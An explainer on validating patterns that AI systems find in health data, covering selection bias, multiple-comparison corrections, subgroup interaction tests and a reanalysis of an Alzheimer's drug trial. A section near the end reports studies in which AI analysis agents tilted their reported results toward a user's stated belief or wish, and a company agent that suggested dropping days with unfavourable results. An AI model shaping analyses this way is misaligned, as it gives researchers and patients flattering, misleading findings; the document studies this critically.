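# Validating patterns that AI systems find in population health data

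## What kinds of patterns do AI systems find in health data, and how can they mislead?

Population health data are health records of large numbers of people, such as hospital notes, insurance claims and clinical trial results. Researchers use AI systems to search these data for three kinds of pattern: groups of patients who respond differently to a treatment, measurements that indicate disease or response to treatment, and clusters of similar patients or of cases in one place. Much of the interest comes from stratified medicine, which means grouping patients by measurable features and choosing treatment according to the group. Validation means finding out whether a pattern is real and whether acting on it helps patients.

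AI systems can now do much of the searching for patterns in health data. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDaS, a Google system in which AI agents propose measurements, run the statistics and debate which candidates to keep. Kim and colleagues ran it on three studies of people with wearable devices, with 9,279 sets of observations in all. In one study, people whose sleep varied more in length tended to have more severe depression, but the link was weak. A model that already used demographic facts explained four percentage points more of the variation in depression when the new measurements were added. Kim and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses that still need testing in new patients, which is the right way to read the results of any such search.

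### Where the data come from, and who is missing

Most health data are collected for purposes other than research. Doctors and nurses write electronic health records to look after patients, hospitals use the same records for billing, and insurance claims are requests for payment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, lists the consequences in *Real-World Data* (2024), its guidance for companies that want to use these sources as evidence. These sources record patients only when they use the health system. Someone who changes insurer stops appearing in the old insurer's claims, and someone who pays privately for treatment of a sexually transmitted infection may leave no claim at all. A missing blood test can mean that the doctor saw no need for it, that the patient never went, or that the result was lost between computer systems. Doctors order tests partly because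 of what they suspect, so a missing test can indicate something about the patient's health, and an algorithm can learn to use this without anyone intending it.

People who avoid or cannot afford care leave few records. *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research* (Fernández-Rhodes, Santana Aponte and Crookes, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of immigrants to the United States who had skipped or postponed care in the past year rose from 22% in 2023 to 29% in 2025. Among those who were probably undocumented, the share rose from 43% to 58%.

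Researchers then remove more people when they clean the data. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, applied 19 common filters for "complete" records to four databases with about 12 million patients. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, a filter requiring at least six years of observation kept 18% of patients. In the same database, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients.

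Biobanks, by contrast, are built for research. They hold blood samples, genetic data, scans and questionnaires from volunteers, often with a link to each person's health records. Their weak point is that volunteers may not represent the wider population. UK Biobank invited nine million people and 5.5% joined, as Chiolero (2026) notes in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*. Those who joined were healthier and better educated than the country as a whole. Our Future Health, a newer British project that aims to enrol five million adults, has a milder version of the same problem. Straub, Benonisdottir and colleagues (2026), in *Phenomic profiles and disease patterns of 1.9 million participants*, found that 13% of the project's participants came from the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods. Among the men, 7.4% smoked, compared with 13.2% in a national health survey.

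This kind of selection can distort the links between traits as well as the averages. Suppose that healthy people and well-educated people are both more likely to volunteer. Volunteers with little schooling will then tend to be healthier than other people with little schooling, so the link between schooling and health will look weaker among volunteers than it is in the whole population. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. Chiolero describes a study that reweighted UK Biobank participants to match the population invited to join. The study found that nearly all the simple associations between demographic traits were biased, and some changed direction after reweighting.

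Disease registries try to record every diagnosed case of a disease, such as cancer, in a defined area, but they are expensive and often slow. Surveys are quicker, but their accuracy depends on who answers. According to Chiolero, a survey of US Facebook users in early 2021 drew about 250,000 responses a week but overestimated COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. A carefully run online panel with about 1,000 responses a week came close to the official figure. More data reduce random error but not bias, so a very large dataset can make people confident in a wrong answer.

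Clinical trials collect data to answer a medical question, follow patients on a fixed schedule, and enroll a narrow range of patients. *Equiflow*, a paper on software that tracks how exclusions change a study's sample, reports that researchers applied the entry criteria of 158 antidepressant trials to 1,271 ordinary outpatients with major depression. On average, the criteria would have excluded 86.1% of them. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* (Cheng, Li and Mao, 2026) compared the participants in 329 cancer trials with US cancer statistics. Black patients' share of trial participants was about a quarter of their share of new cases, and Hispanic patients' share was half their share of new cases. Some of that gap probably reflects trials that recruit worldwide, although the study left out several cancers that are more common in Asia to limit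 this effect.

### The three kinds of pattern

A subgroup effect is a difference in how well a treatment works between one group of patients and the rest. For example, a trial might show that a blood-pressure drug prevents two strokes for every 100 people who take it. A model searching the trial data might then find that the drug prevented eight strokes per 100 among the quarter of participants with poor kidney function, and none among everyone else. If that difference is real, the drug does not protect most of these patients from strokes. But it may be due to chance, because the model could have split the participants in thousands of other ways. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) write in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that small groups are "easy to discover by chance". Searching through many candidate groups also tends to exaggerate the effects found.

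A biomarker is a measurement that signals disease, its likely course or the response to a treatment. It can be a protein in the blood, a feature of a scan or a habit that a watch records. For example, an algorithm might find that one blood protein is high in people who develop Parkinson's disease five years later. The finding would be valuable, unless the laboratory had stored those people's samples for longer than everyone else's and the protein level rises in the freezer. Results can also depend on how researchers compute a trait from heart or brain scans. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a paper on an artificial biobank for training AI scientists, cites studies in which that choice changed the biological associations found.

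A patient cluster is a group of patients that an algorithm puts together because their data are similar. For example, an algorithm might sort 10,000 people with asthma into four clusters, one of them mostly older people with obesity and few allergies, and doctors might wonder whether those patients need a different inhaler. In *Comorbidity patterns and sex differences in late-onset Alzheimer's disease using electronic records*, researchers sorted 8,363 patients of one Californian university hospital into five clusters by their other illnesses, then checked the result in 25,896 patients from the wider university system. Such a check is useful because a clustering algorithm always returns clusters. Bi and colleagues point out that it will divide even a uniform population, and that the groups can look strikingly different. In *Capturing clinical heterogeneity*, Long (2026) warns that clusters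 in claims and health records may also reflect where the data came from instead of any clinical difference.

A geographic cluster is a higher number of cases of a disease than expected in one place and period. For example, a town might have nine cases of childhood leukaemia in five years when the national rate would give about three. There may be a local cause, but a country has thousands of towns, and in any five years a few of them will have many more cases than expected by chance alone.

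### Prognostic and predictive biomarkers

People often confuse prognostic and predictive biomarkers. A prognostic biomarker forecasts how a patient will fare, whatever the treatment. A predictive biomarker forecasts whether a particular treatment will help a patient more than the alternative, so only this type can help a doctor choose between treatments.

The made-up trial below shows the difference. It randomly assigned half the patients to a new drug and half to standard care. In each arm, half the patients have marker A and half have marker B, independently of marker A.

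| Patients | Alive after five years, new drug | Alive after five years, standard care | Extra survivors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With marker A | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 |
| Without marker A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20 |
| With marker B | 65 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 40 |
| Without marker B | 65 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0 |

Marker A is prognostic. Patients who have it do much better, but the drug saves 20 lives per 100 patients whether or not they have the marker, so testing for A would not help anyone decide who should get the drug. Marker B is predictive, because only patients who have it benefit from the drug.

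Without the standard-care column, a reader would wrongly conclude that A identifies the people for whom the drug works and that B is useless. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group uses survival curves to make this point in *Understanding Prognostic versus Predictive Biomarkers*, and concludes that prognostic and predictive biomarkers generally cannot be told apart in data on treated patients alone. Researchers usually need to compare treatment with control, both in patients with the marker and in patients without it. The group allows an exception when there is compelling early evidence that a drug will not work without the marker. For instance, developers of the melanoma drug vemurafenib ran their definitive trials only in patients with a particular mutation.

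Even a predictive marker may not change what a doctor does. If a drug saved 40 lives per 100 patients in one group and 10 in the other, both groups would normally want it, unless side effects or cost outweighed the smaller benefit.

### Terms used in testing a pattern

In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign patients at random to the treatment or the comparison. The two groups therefore start out alike on average, even in features that nobody measured. If they end up different, the cause is either the treatment or luck, provided the researchers follow up both groups in the same way.

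A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. It is not the probability that the finding is false, and it does not measure how large or important an effect is. In one of the CoDaS studies, the correlation between irregular bedtimes and depression was 0.126, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, yet the p-value was below 0.001.

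*Multiple comparisons* means testing many hypotheses, some of which will look significant by chance. Researchers often count a p-value below 0.05 as significant, and a test for an effect that does not exist will meet that threshold about one time in twenty. An AI system that runs thousands of tests will produce many of these false positives unless its users set a stricter standard.

*Confounding* is a misleading association produced by a third factor that affects both things being compared. If coffee drinkers are more likely than other people to smoke, they will have more lung cancer even if coffee is harmless. Randomised trials protect comparisons between treatments from confounding. Health records do not, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that can also affect the outcome.

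*Held-out data* are data kept out of every step of the search and used only to test its result. *CPAgents* (2026) describes AI agents that build disease markers from the heart scans of 26,893 UK Biobank participants. The agents searched and tuned on 80% of the data, and the researchers held out the other 20% for a single final test. Such a test guards against patterns that appear by chance, but the held-out people are also UK Biobank volunteers and share whatever is unusual about that group.

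*Dataset shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. It can come from a new scanner, a change in billing codes or a different mix of patients. Acitores Cortina and colleagues found that about 94% of UK Biobank's participants are white and 0.7% are Black, while 20% of the participants they studied in All of Us, a US biobank, are Black. A marker that works in one biobank may therefore fail in the other.

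An *opaque model* is one where people cannot easily follow how it gets from input to output. A neural network with millions of adjustable numbers is opaque, unlike a risk score that adds up six items on a sheet of paper. An opaque model can still be correct, but some errors are harder to notice, such as when a network recognises the hospital's X-ray machine instead of the disease.

### The order of the checks

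A pattern can fail for several unrelated reasons, and it makes sense to check first for those that are easiest to detect. Researchers can often use the data they already have to test whether a pattern arose by chance, but showing that using it benefits patients usually takes a new trial.

1. Chance: would a search this wide have found something equally striking in data with no real pattern?
2. Artefact: does the pattern come from the patients, or from the way people collected, coded and processed the data?
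3. Cause: does one thing bring about the other, or does a third factor or a doctor's decision explain both? A marker can forecast well without being a cause, but a claim that a treatment works better in one group is a claim about cause.
4. Transfer to other patients: does the pattern hold in another hospital, another population or a later year?
5. Benefit to patients: do patients do better when care follows the finding than when it does not? An accurate forecast of a disease that nobody can treat may pass every earlier check and fail this one.

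## How many apparent discoveries would chance alone produce?

With the usual significance threshold of 0.05, one test of an association that does not exist has a 95% chance of avoiding a false positive. With two independent tests, the chance of avoiding a false positive both times is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. Each further test multiplies that figure by 0.95 again. If α is the significance threshold and m is the number of tests, the chance of at least one false positive is:

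1 − (1 − α)^m

The family-wise error rate is the probability that chance alone produces at least one false positive in a set of tests. With a threshold of 0.05, it is 40% for 10 independent tests, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Health measurements are rarely independent. People with large waists, for example, also tend to have high blood sugar. When measurements are correlated, false positives tend to occur together, so the chance of getting at least one is usually lower than the formula gives. But a thousand tests of associations that do not exist will still produce 50 false positives on average.

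### What share of significant findings are true?

Suppose an AI system tests 1,000 measurements for a link with a disease, and 50 of the links are real. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. If the power is 80%, the system will find 40 of the 50 real links. It will also find about 47 false ones, because 5% of the other 950 tests will be significant by chance. More than half of its discoveries are therefore false, although every one has a p-value below 0.05.

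The share of findings that are true depends on how many of the tested links are real. If only 10 of the 1,000 links were real, the system would report 8 true findings and about 50 false ones. The share also depends on the size of the study. With 50 real links but a power of 20%, which is common in small studies, the system would report 10 true findings and about 47 false ones. An AI system that adds thousands of implausible candidates to a search will usually lower that share.

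### Correcting for a known number of tests

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For ten tests, a p-value must be at or below 0.005 instead of 0.05 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, even when the tests are correlated.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all those declared significant. To keep this rate at 5%, researchers take four steps:

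1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05.
3. Find the highest-ranked p-value that is at or below its own limit.
4. Declare that result significant, along with every result that has a smaller p-value.

In this made-up example, researchers tested ten blood proteins for a link with asthma.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Significant with Benjamini-Hochberg | Significant with Bonferroni |
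|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.210 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.460 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.740 | 0.050 | No | No |

Without correction, seven proteins would count as significant. Bonferroni keeps two and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five. The third protein's p-value is above its own limit, but the protein still counts because the fifth protein's p-value is below its limit. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts all five because ten tests with a cut-off of 0.024 would produce at most 0.24 false positives on average. Five proteins meet that cut-off, and 0.24 is just under 5% of five.

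The Bonferroni correction suits a small number of planned tests where one false positive would do serious harm, such as a trial that decides whether patients get a new drug. For a wide search whose results will be tested further, a few false leads are acceptable, so Benjamini-Hochberg is a better fit. Its 5% false discovery rate applies to the list of findings as a whole, so findings that barely pass the cutoff are more likely to be false than those with the smallest p-values.

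Applying both methods to the earlier search of 1,000 measurements shows their drawbacks. The figures are calculated assuming that all 50 real links are equally strong.

| Correction | Largest p-value accepted | True findings, out of 50 | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 40 | About 47 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | About 0.00075 | About 14 | About 0.7 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00005 | About 5 | About 0.05 |

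Both corrections remove nearly all the false findings, but they also remove most of the true ones, which only more data can recover. Geneticists accepted this tradeoff after many early findings failed to replicate. They now usually require a p-value below 0.00000005, roughly the Bonferroni threshold for a million tests, and study hundreds of thousands of people to meet it.

### When the number of analyses is unknown

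Both corrections depend on the number of tests performed, which a published paper may not report accurately. A researcher who wants to know whether a blood marker is linked to diabetes has to decide which years of data to use, whom to exclude, how to define diabetes and which other factors to adjust for. With four ranges of years, three exclusion rules, three definitions and five sets of adjustments, there are 180 possible analyses. If the researcher tries many of them and publishes only the one with the smallest p-value, readers see a single test that seems to need no correction. Statisticians call this *p-hacking*. It can happen without intent to deceive, because researchers may look harder for mistakes after a disappointing result than after a pleasing one.

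Researchers have documented the problem in the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). This survey combines interviews, medical examinations and laboratory tests, and recruits a new group of about 10,000 people for each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the data and easily analyse them with free software. The latest survey has more than 700 variables, which form about 245,000 pairs. If no two variables were related, about 12,000 of those pairs would still be statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

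*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 NHANES papers, in 147 journals, that linked one predictor to one health condition. An average of four a year came out between 2014 and 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The search covered only papers with certain words in the title, so the full number is probably higher.

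Many of the papers used only part of the data. Fourteen studied the same index of inflammation, calculated from blood counts, and ten of those left out available years. Two linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. Across all 341 papers, the median analysis covered four years. Selective analysis would produce unexplained gaps like these, but some authors may have had good reasons for their choices, and Suchak and colleagues could not tell which of them had picked the years after seeing the results.

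Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, none of which had corrected for the tests in the others. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 p-values as one set and applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of Benjamini-Hochberg that works for any pattern of correlation. With 28 tests, its significance thresholds are about four times smaller than Benjamini-Hochberg's. Thirteen findings remained significant, including links with blood cadmium and vitamin C intake, while the other 15, including links with vitamin D and the Mediterranean diet, did not.

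That result depends heavily on the choice of correction. The largest of the 28 p-values was 0.044, so the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have kept all 28 findings. The count of 28 tests is also too low, because the review included only papers that reported a significant link. Other researchers may have tested hundreds of NHANES variables against depression without finding a link or publishing their results. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can determine the true number of tests. Their correction shows that many of the findings were fragile, but not how many were false.

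Repeated analyses of the same survey do not rule out chance either. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that covered the same predictor and outcome as at least one other paper. The number of such papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three predictor-outcome pairs had six papers each. If six papers analyze the same survey participants, a chance pattern in the data would appear in all six, and their agreement can look like replication.

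### Growth in nine datasets, and the evidence that AI wrote the papers

The problem probably extends well beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, counted papers that named any of 36 health datasets in the title or abstract. They used the counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the next three years. Nine datasets had a 2025 count above the forecast's margin of error, including NHANES, UK Biobank, the Global Burden of Disease Study and the FDA's database of reported drug side effects.

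The nine datasets together produced 7,655 papers in 2022 and 23,005 in 2025. The forecast for 2025 was about 11,400, so the estimated excess was 11,577 papers, or half of that year's total. Papers mentioning "genomics", which Spick and colleagues used for comparison, grew by a factor of only 1.4 over the same period. Some of the excess papers may be sound. UK Biobank, for example, released new data during these years. The forecasts also rest on only nine years of counts, a short period for predicting a trend.

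The evidence that AI wrote these papers is circumstantial. Growth sped up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and titles became more alike. Among papers that used CDC WONDER, a US government database that includes death records, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%. But the timing varied, with NHANES papers surging in 2023, papers on drug side effects in 2024, and CDC WONDER papers mostly in 2025. Templates and ready-made software can also produce near-identical papers without a language model. Neither Suchak and colleagues nor Spick and colleagues tested the papers for machine-written text.

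It is also unclear who is behind the growth. Both groups suspect *paper mills*, businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts to researchers who need publications. Authors affiliated with Chinese institutions account for much of the increase, but papers using TriNetX, a commercial network of patient records, grew mainly in the United States. Spick and colleagues say they cannot distinguish organised mass production from many individuals using language models on their own. AI probably helped to write many of the papers, but nobody has measured how many, and the statistical problem is the same whoever wrote them.

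The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) advises reviewers of medical evidence to look for formulaic titles, implausibly large effects, and a lack of preregistration or correction for false discoveries. Reviewers can catch careless papers this way, but a capable AI agent can produce an analysis that shows none of these signs.

### Do AI agents search for the results people want?

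In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents data on four disputed questions, including whether coffee affects health, which the agents studied using NHANES data. They gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs and asked for a rigorous analysis, without requesting a particular result. Each of the 160 agents fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report.

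On all four questions, the reported results favoured the belief in the instructions. Agents told that coffee is healthy reported more favourable effects than agents told that it is harmful. On another question, whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, Miao and colleagues also shuffled the data to remove any real link, and agents with opposing beliefs still reached opposite conclusions. In the first round, agents on the two sides got nearly the same results. The gap grew as they tried more models and again when they chose which one to report.

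Reviewers could not have caught this by looking for mistakes. A separate AI system found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses. Human experts checked 40 of them, and a majority of the experts passed 31. Each agent took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so someone who wants a particular answer can afford to keep trying.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used four language models to run 4,946 analyses of three non-medical datasets. Their instructions to the models ranged from sceptical to openly encouraging p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those extremes, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses run under the most extreme instructions and 23% of those run under neutral ones,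 so auditing reduced the bias but did not remove it.

Nobody knew the right answer in these two experiments, except in the shuffled immigration data. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) simulated hospital prices before and after a merger that raised them by about 4% on average, so the right answer was known. They collected 2,160 responses from 14 models, and half of the responses were based on a copy of the data relabelled as shop sales. Some prompts asked neutrally for the effect, while others included a wish such as "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt tended to shift their answers the most when the user wanted to see no effect. These models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

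Other results are more reassuring. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran two newer agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the immigration question. With neutral instructions, 77% of Claude Code's estimates and 61% of Codex's were not statistically significant, compared with 59% for a sample of human teams. If the agents had been searching for significant results, they would probably have found more. Giving them a prior belief did not meaningfully change their estimates or conclusions. Explicitly asking them to confirm the hypothesis changed Claude Code's written conclusions much more than its estimates, and had little effect on Codex.

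The results may differ from Miao and colleagues' because the tasks differed. Miao and colleagues' agents had to try 100 models and report one, which leaves far more room for selection than reporting every estimate. The agents also ran on different language models, so the cause is uncertain. The experiments give little reason to think that AI agents p-hack when the instructions are neutral, but good reason to worry about what they do when users reveal which result they would welcome, as researchers often do.

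Evidence from everyday use points the same way, although it comes from business. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps staff at Meta analyse product experiments. In some sessions, the agent suggested removing days with unfavourable results. Some users asked for this kind of help, such as checking whether any seven-day period was significant. The paper does not give a rate, so the behaviour could be rare.

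### Preregistration and complete logs

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated analysis plan before seeing the data. The plan fixes the years, exclusions, outcomes and models, so readers know how many tests there were and can see any later changes. It works best when the data do not exist yet, as in a new trial. With a public dataset, a researcher can run the analysis and then register the successful version.

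*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the same weakness in studies that use a language model as a measuring tool, for instance to judge from food diaries whether people ate less. Anyone can try a public model repeatedly before registering a plan, so the paper proposes registering the plan for a model that has not been released yet. The equivalent for NHANES would be to register a finding from past surveys and test it on participants in the next one. Testing on held-out data follows a similar principle.

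A plan also does not prevent extra analyses. In the comparison by Alizadeh and colleagues, human teams ran about 1.8 times as many models as they had planned. Claude Code planned about 20 per run and ran 53 on average, while Codex stayed close to its plan.

Keeping a log of every analysis deals with this more directly, and AI agents make that easy because software can record each step. Miao and colleagues used such logs to measure how unusual a published result is. They had agents with different beliefs run thousands of analyses of the immigration data, removed those with major errors, and compared the rest with 897 results from human teams. Of the human results, 13.5% fell among the most extreme 5% of analyses, compared with the 5% expected if they had been typical. Among the statistically significant human results, the figure was 40%. The comparison cost about $100. The rankings depend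 on which analyses the agents try, but a second set of agents built on a different language model gave very similar ones.

A log of analyses is useful only if it is complete. A researcher could search the data privately and then repeat only the successful analysis on a system that keeps records. Suchak and colleagues therefore want data providers to issue account numbers that authors must quote in their papers. They also point to OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying English health records. Researchers run their code on the platform instead of downloading the records, and the platform publishes a log of what they ran.

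## Does a treatment really work better in the patients a model picks out?

A common mistake is to conclude that a treatment works better in one group of patients because its effect was statistically significant there and not in another group. Suppose a drug improves memory scores by 10 points in women and 6 points in men, and each estimate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 4 points. The p-value is 0.01 for women and 0.13 for men. But the two effects differ by only 4 points, with a standard error of 5.7 points, so the p-value for the difference is 0.48. The trial gives no good reason to think that the drug works better in women.

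Even when a treatment works equally well in everyone, a trial will often find a significant effect in one group of patients but not in another, because each group contains fewer patients than the whole trial. If a trial has 80% power to detect a drug's overall effect and researchers split the patients into two equal groups, each group has only about a 51% chance of a significant result. The chance that exactly one group reaches significance is about 50%.

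An *interaction test* is a statistical test of whether a treatment effect differs between groups. Researchers estimate the effect in each group and divide the difference between the two estimates by its standard error. In the memory example, the standard error is √(4² + 4²) = 5.7, so the ratio is 4 / 5.7 = 0.7, below the value of about 2 needed for significance at the 0.05 level.

Whether a treatment works better in the patients a model picks out can depend on how researchers express the effect. A drug that prevents a quarter of deaths at every level of risk saves 10 lives per 100 patients whose risk of dying is 40%, and 1 life per 100 patients whose risk is 4%. The drug works better in the higher-risk group if researchers count lives saved per 100 patients, but equally well in both groups if they use the percentage reduction in deaths.

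### Why interaction tests need such large trials

Suppose a trial has N patients, half on a drug and half on placebo, and their outcomes have standard deviation σ. The variance of an average (its standard error squared) is σ² divided by the number of patients averaged. The variance of the difference between two independent estimates is the sum of their variances.

1. The overall effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 patients each. Its variance is 2σ²/N + 2σ²/N = 4σ²/N.
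2. The effect within one half of the patients is the difference between two averages of N/4 patients each. Its variance is 8σ²/N.
3. The interaction is the difference between the effects in the two halves. Its variance is 16σ²/N.

The standard error is therefore 2σ/√N for the overall effect and 4σ/√N for the interaction, which is twice as large. To detect an interaction as large as the overall effect with the same power, researchers have to halve its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so this takes four times as many patients. Detecting an interaction half as large as the overall effect takes sixteen times as many patients as detecting the overall effect.

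Detecting an interaction takes more patients when the groups are unequal. If one group contains a third of the patients, a trial needs 4.5 times the sample size required for the overall effect to detect an interaction of the same size, and 18 times to detect one half as large. Even with equal groups, a trial with 80% power to detect its overall effect has 29% power to detect an interaction of the same size and 11% power to detect one half as large. A non-significant interaction test is therefore weak evidence that a treatment works equally well in everyone. When an interaction in such a trial is significant, its estimated size is usually too large.

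### Aspirin and star signs

The classic warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988. Aspirin reduced deaths from heart and blood vessel disease over five weeks by 23%. To show how misleading subgroups can be, the investigators also divided the patients by star sign. Deaths were 9% higher with aspirin among patients born under Gemini or Libra, and 28% lower among everyone else.

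An interaction test alone would not have been enough to identify this as a chance finding. The p-value for a difference in treatment effect between those two signs and the other ten, calculated from the published figures, is below 0.01. But anyone who chooses groups after seeing the results has to allow for all the groups they could have chosen. There are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0008, which this result does not meet.

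### The AMARANTH reanalysis

A 2025 study of a failed Alzheimer's trial avoided that problem by using a model trained on people outside the trial. The drug, lanabecestat, blocks an enzyme that the body needs to make amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. The trial, AMARANTH, randomly assigned 2,218 patients with early or mild disease to 20 mg a day, 50 mg a day or placebo (Wessels, Tariot and colleagues, 2020, *Efficacy and Safety of Lanabecestat*). It was meant to follow them for 104 weeks, but the sponsors stopped it early after an analysis showed it was unlikely to succeed, and only 539 patients completed it. The drug did not slow cognitive decline.

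Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, reanalysed the data using a model that forecasts how quickly a person will progress towards Alzheimer's disease. They had trained it on 256 volunteers from a separate research project, 100 classed as stable and 156 as declining. The model uses three measurements: the amount of amyloid on a brain scan, the density of grey matter in a region important for memory, and a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. It correctly classified 91% of the volunteers in cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on some of them and testing on the rest. However, the labels were imperfect, because 81 of the 156 "declining" volunteers were classed that way because they had been diagnosed with dementia before the scan, not because they developed it afterwards.

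The model gives each patient a score. Vaghari and colleagues classed patients who scored between 0 and 1 as slow progressors and those above 1 as rapid progressors. They set these limits using the build-up of tau, another Alzheimer's protein, in the research volunteers. They then scored the AMARANTH patients from measurements taken before treatment, and analysed 435 slow and 919 rapid progressors. The model needs an amyloid level, but they report amyloid scans for only 434 of these 1,354 patients and do not explain how they scored the others.

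For their main result, Vaghari and colleagues compared each treated group with the placebo group on the change in Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SOB) score from the start to week 104. The CDR-SOB is an 18-point scale on which a higher score means worse memory and daily functioning.

| Group | Treatment | Patients at start | With a week-104 score | p-value against placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
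| Slow | Placebo | 142 | 47 | – |
| Slow | 20 mg | 133 | 36 | 0.68 |
| Slow | 50 mg | 160 | 41 | 0.016 |
| Rapid | Placebo | 312 | 90 | – |
| Rapid | 20 mg | 313 | 99 | 0.60 |
| Rapid | 50 mg | 294 | 71 | 0.80 |

Slow progressors on 50 mg declined significantly less than those on placebo. Vaghari and colleagues report a 46% reduction but do not give the formula. Average scores, which rise as patients decline, increased by 33.64% on the drug and 77.13% on placebo, so the increase was 56% smaller on the drug. The averages from their statistical model, 1.03 points on the drug and 2.21 on placebo, give a 53% reduction. Comparing the percentage increases reproduces the figure they report for a second scale, so the 46% may be a mistake or may come from a different calculation.

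The uncertainty matters more than the exact figure. Only 88 slow progressors on 50 mg or placebo had a week-104 score. If the estimate is 46%, the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 83%.

### Is the difference between slow and rapid progressors real?

Unlike many subgroup studies, Vaghari and colleagues ran an interaction test, a three-way test of whether the differences between treatments over time depended on the patient's group. They report p below 0.05, and their test statistic corresponds to a p of about 0.03. This is some evidence of a subgroup effect, but not strong evidence. The test also covers both doses and all visits together.

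The evidence behind the 46% is weaker than it looks. Two doses and two groups make four comparisons, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and the p-value of 0.016 is above it. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the smallest of four p-values is the same, so the result misses that too. Vaghari and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons when comparing the averages from their statistical model, but they don't mention correcting the tests in the table.

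Those model averages are the best evidence for the claim. The model also uses earlier visits by patients who had no week-104 score, so it discards less data. Slow progressors on 50 mg worsened by 1.18 points less than those on placebo, while rapid progressors on 50 mg worsened by 0.12 points more. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.003 for the difference between these effects. The difference would remain significant after correcting for eight comparisons (two doses, two follow-up visits and two scales).

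Some of the apparent benefit may come from which patients had usable data, or from differences between the two statistical models, rather than from the sorting of patients. In the full trial, patients on 50 mg worsened slightly more than those on placebo, by 3.17 points against 3.02. Among the 1,354 patients in the reanalysis, those on 50 mg worsened less than those on placebo, by 1.97 points against 2.51, even before any split into slow and rapid groups.

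If the model separates slow from rapid progressors, slow progressors on placebo should decline more slowly than rapid progressors on placebo. On CDR-SOB, the two placebo groups did not differ significantly in their decline (p = 0.38), and the slow group's scores worsened by a slightly larger percentage. The drug may look effective among slow progressors partly because the 47 who took placebo and reached week 104 happened to do badly.

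Results were less favourable on a second scale, the 13-item Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale (ADAS-Cog13), which tests memory, language and other mental abilities. Scores rose by 18.62% among slow progressors on 50 mg and 30.77% among those on placebo. That is a 39% smaller increase, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). The reduction was only 15% when calculated from the statistical model's averages. The three-way interaction was not significant either (p = 0.32).

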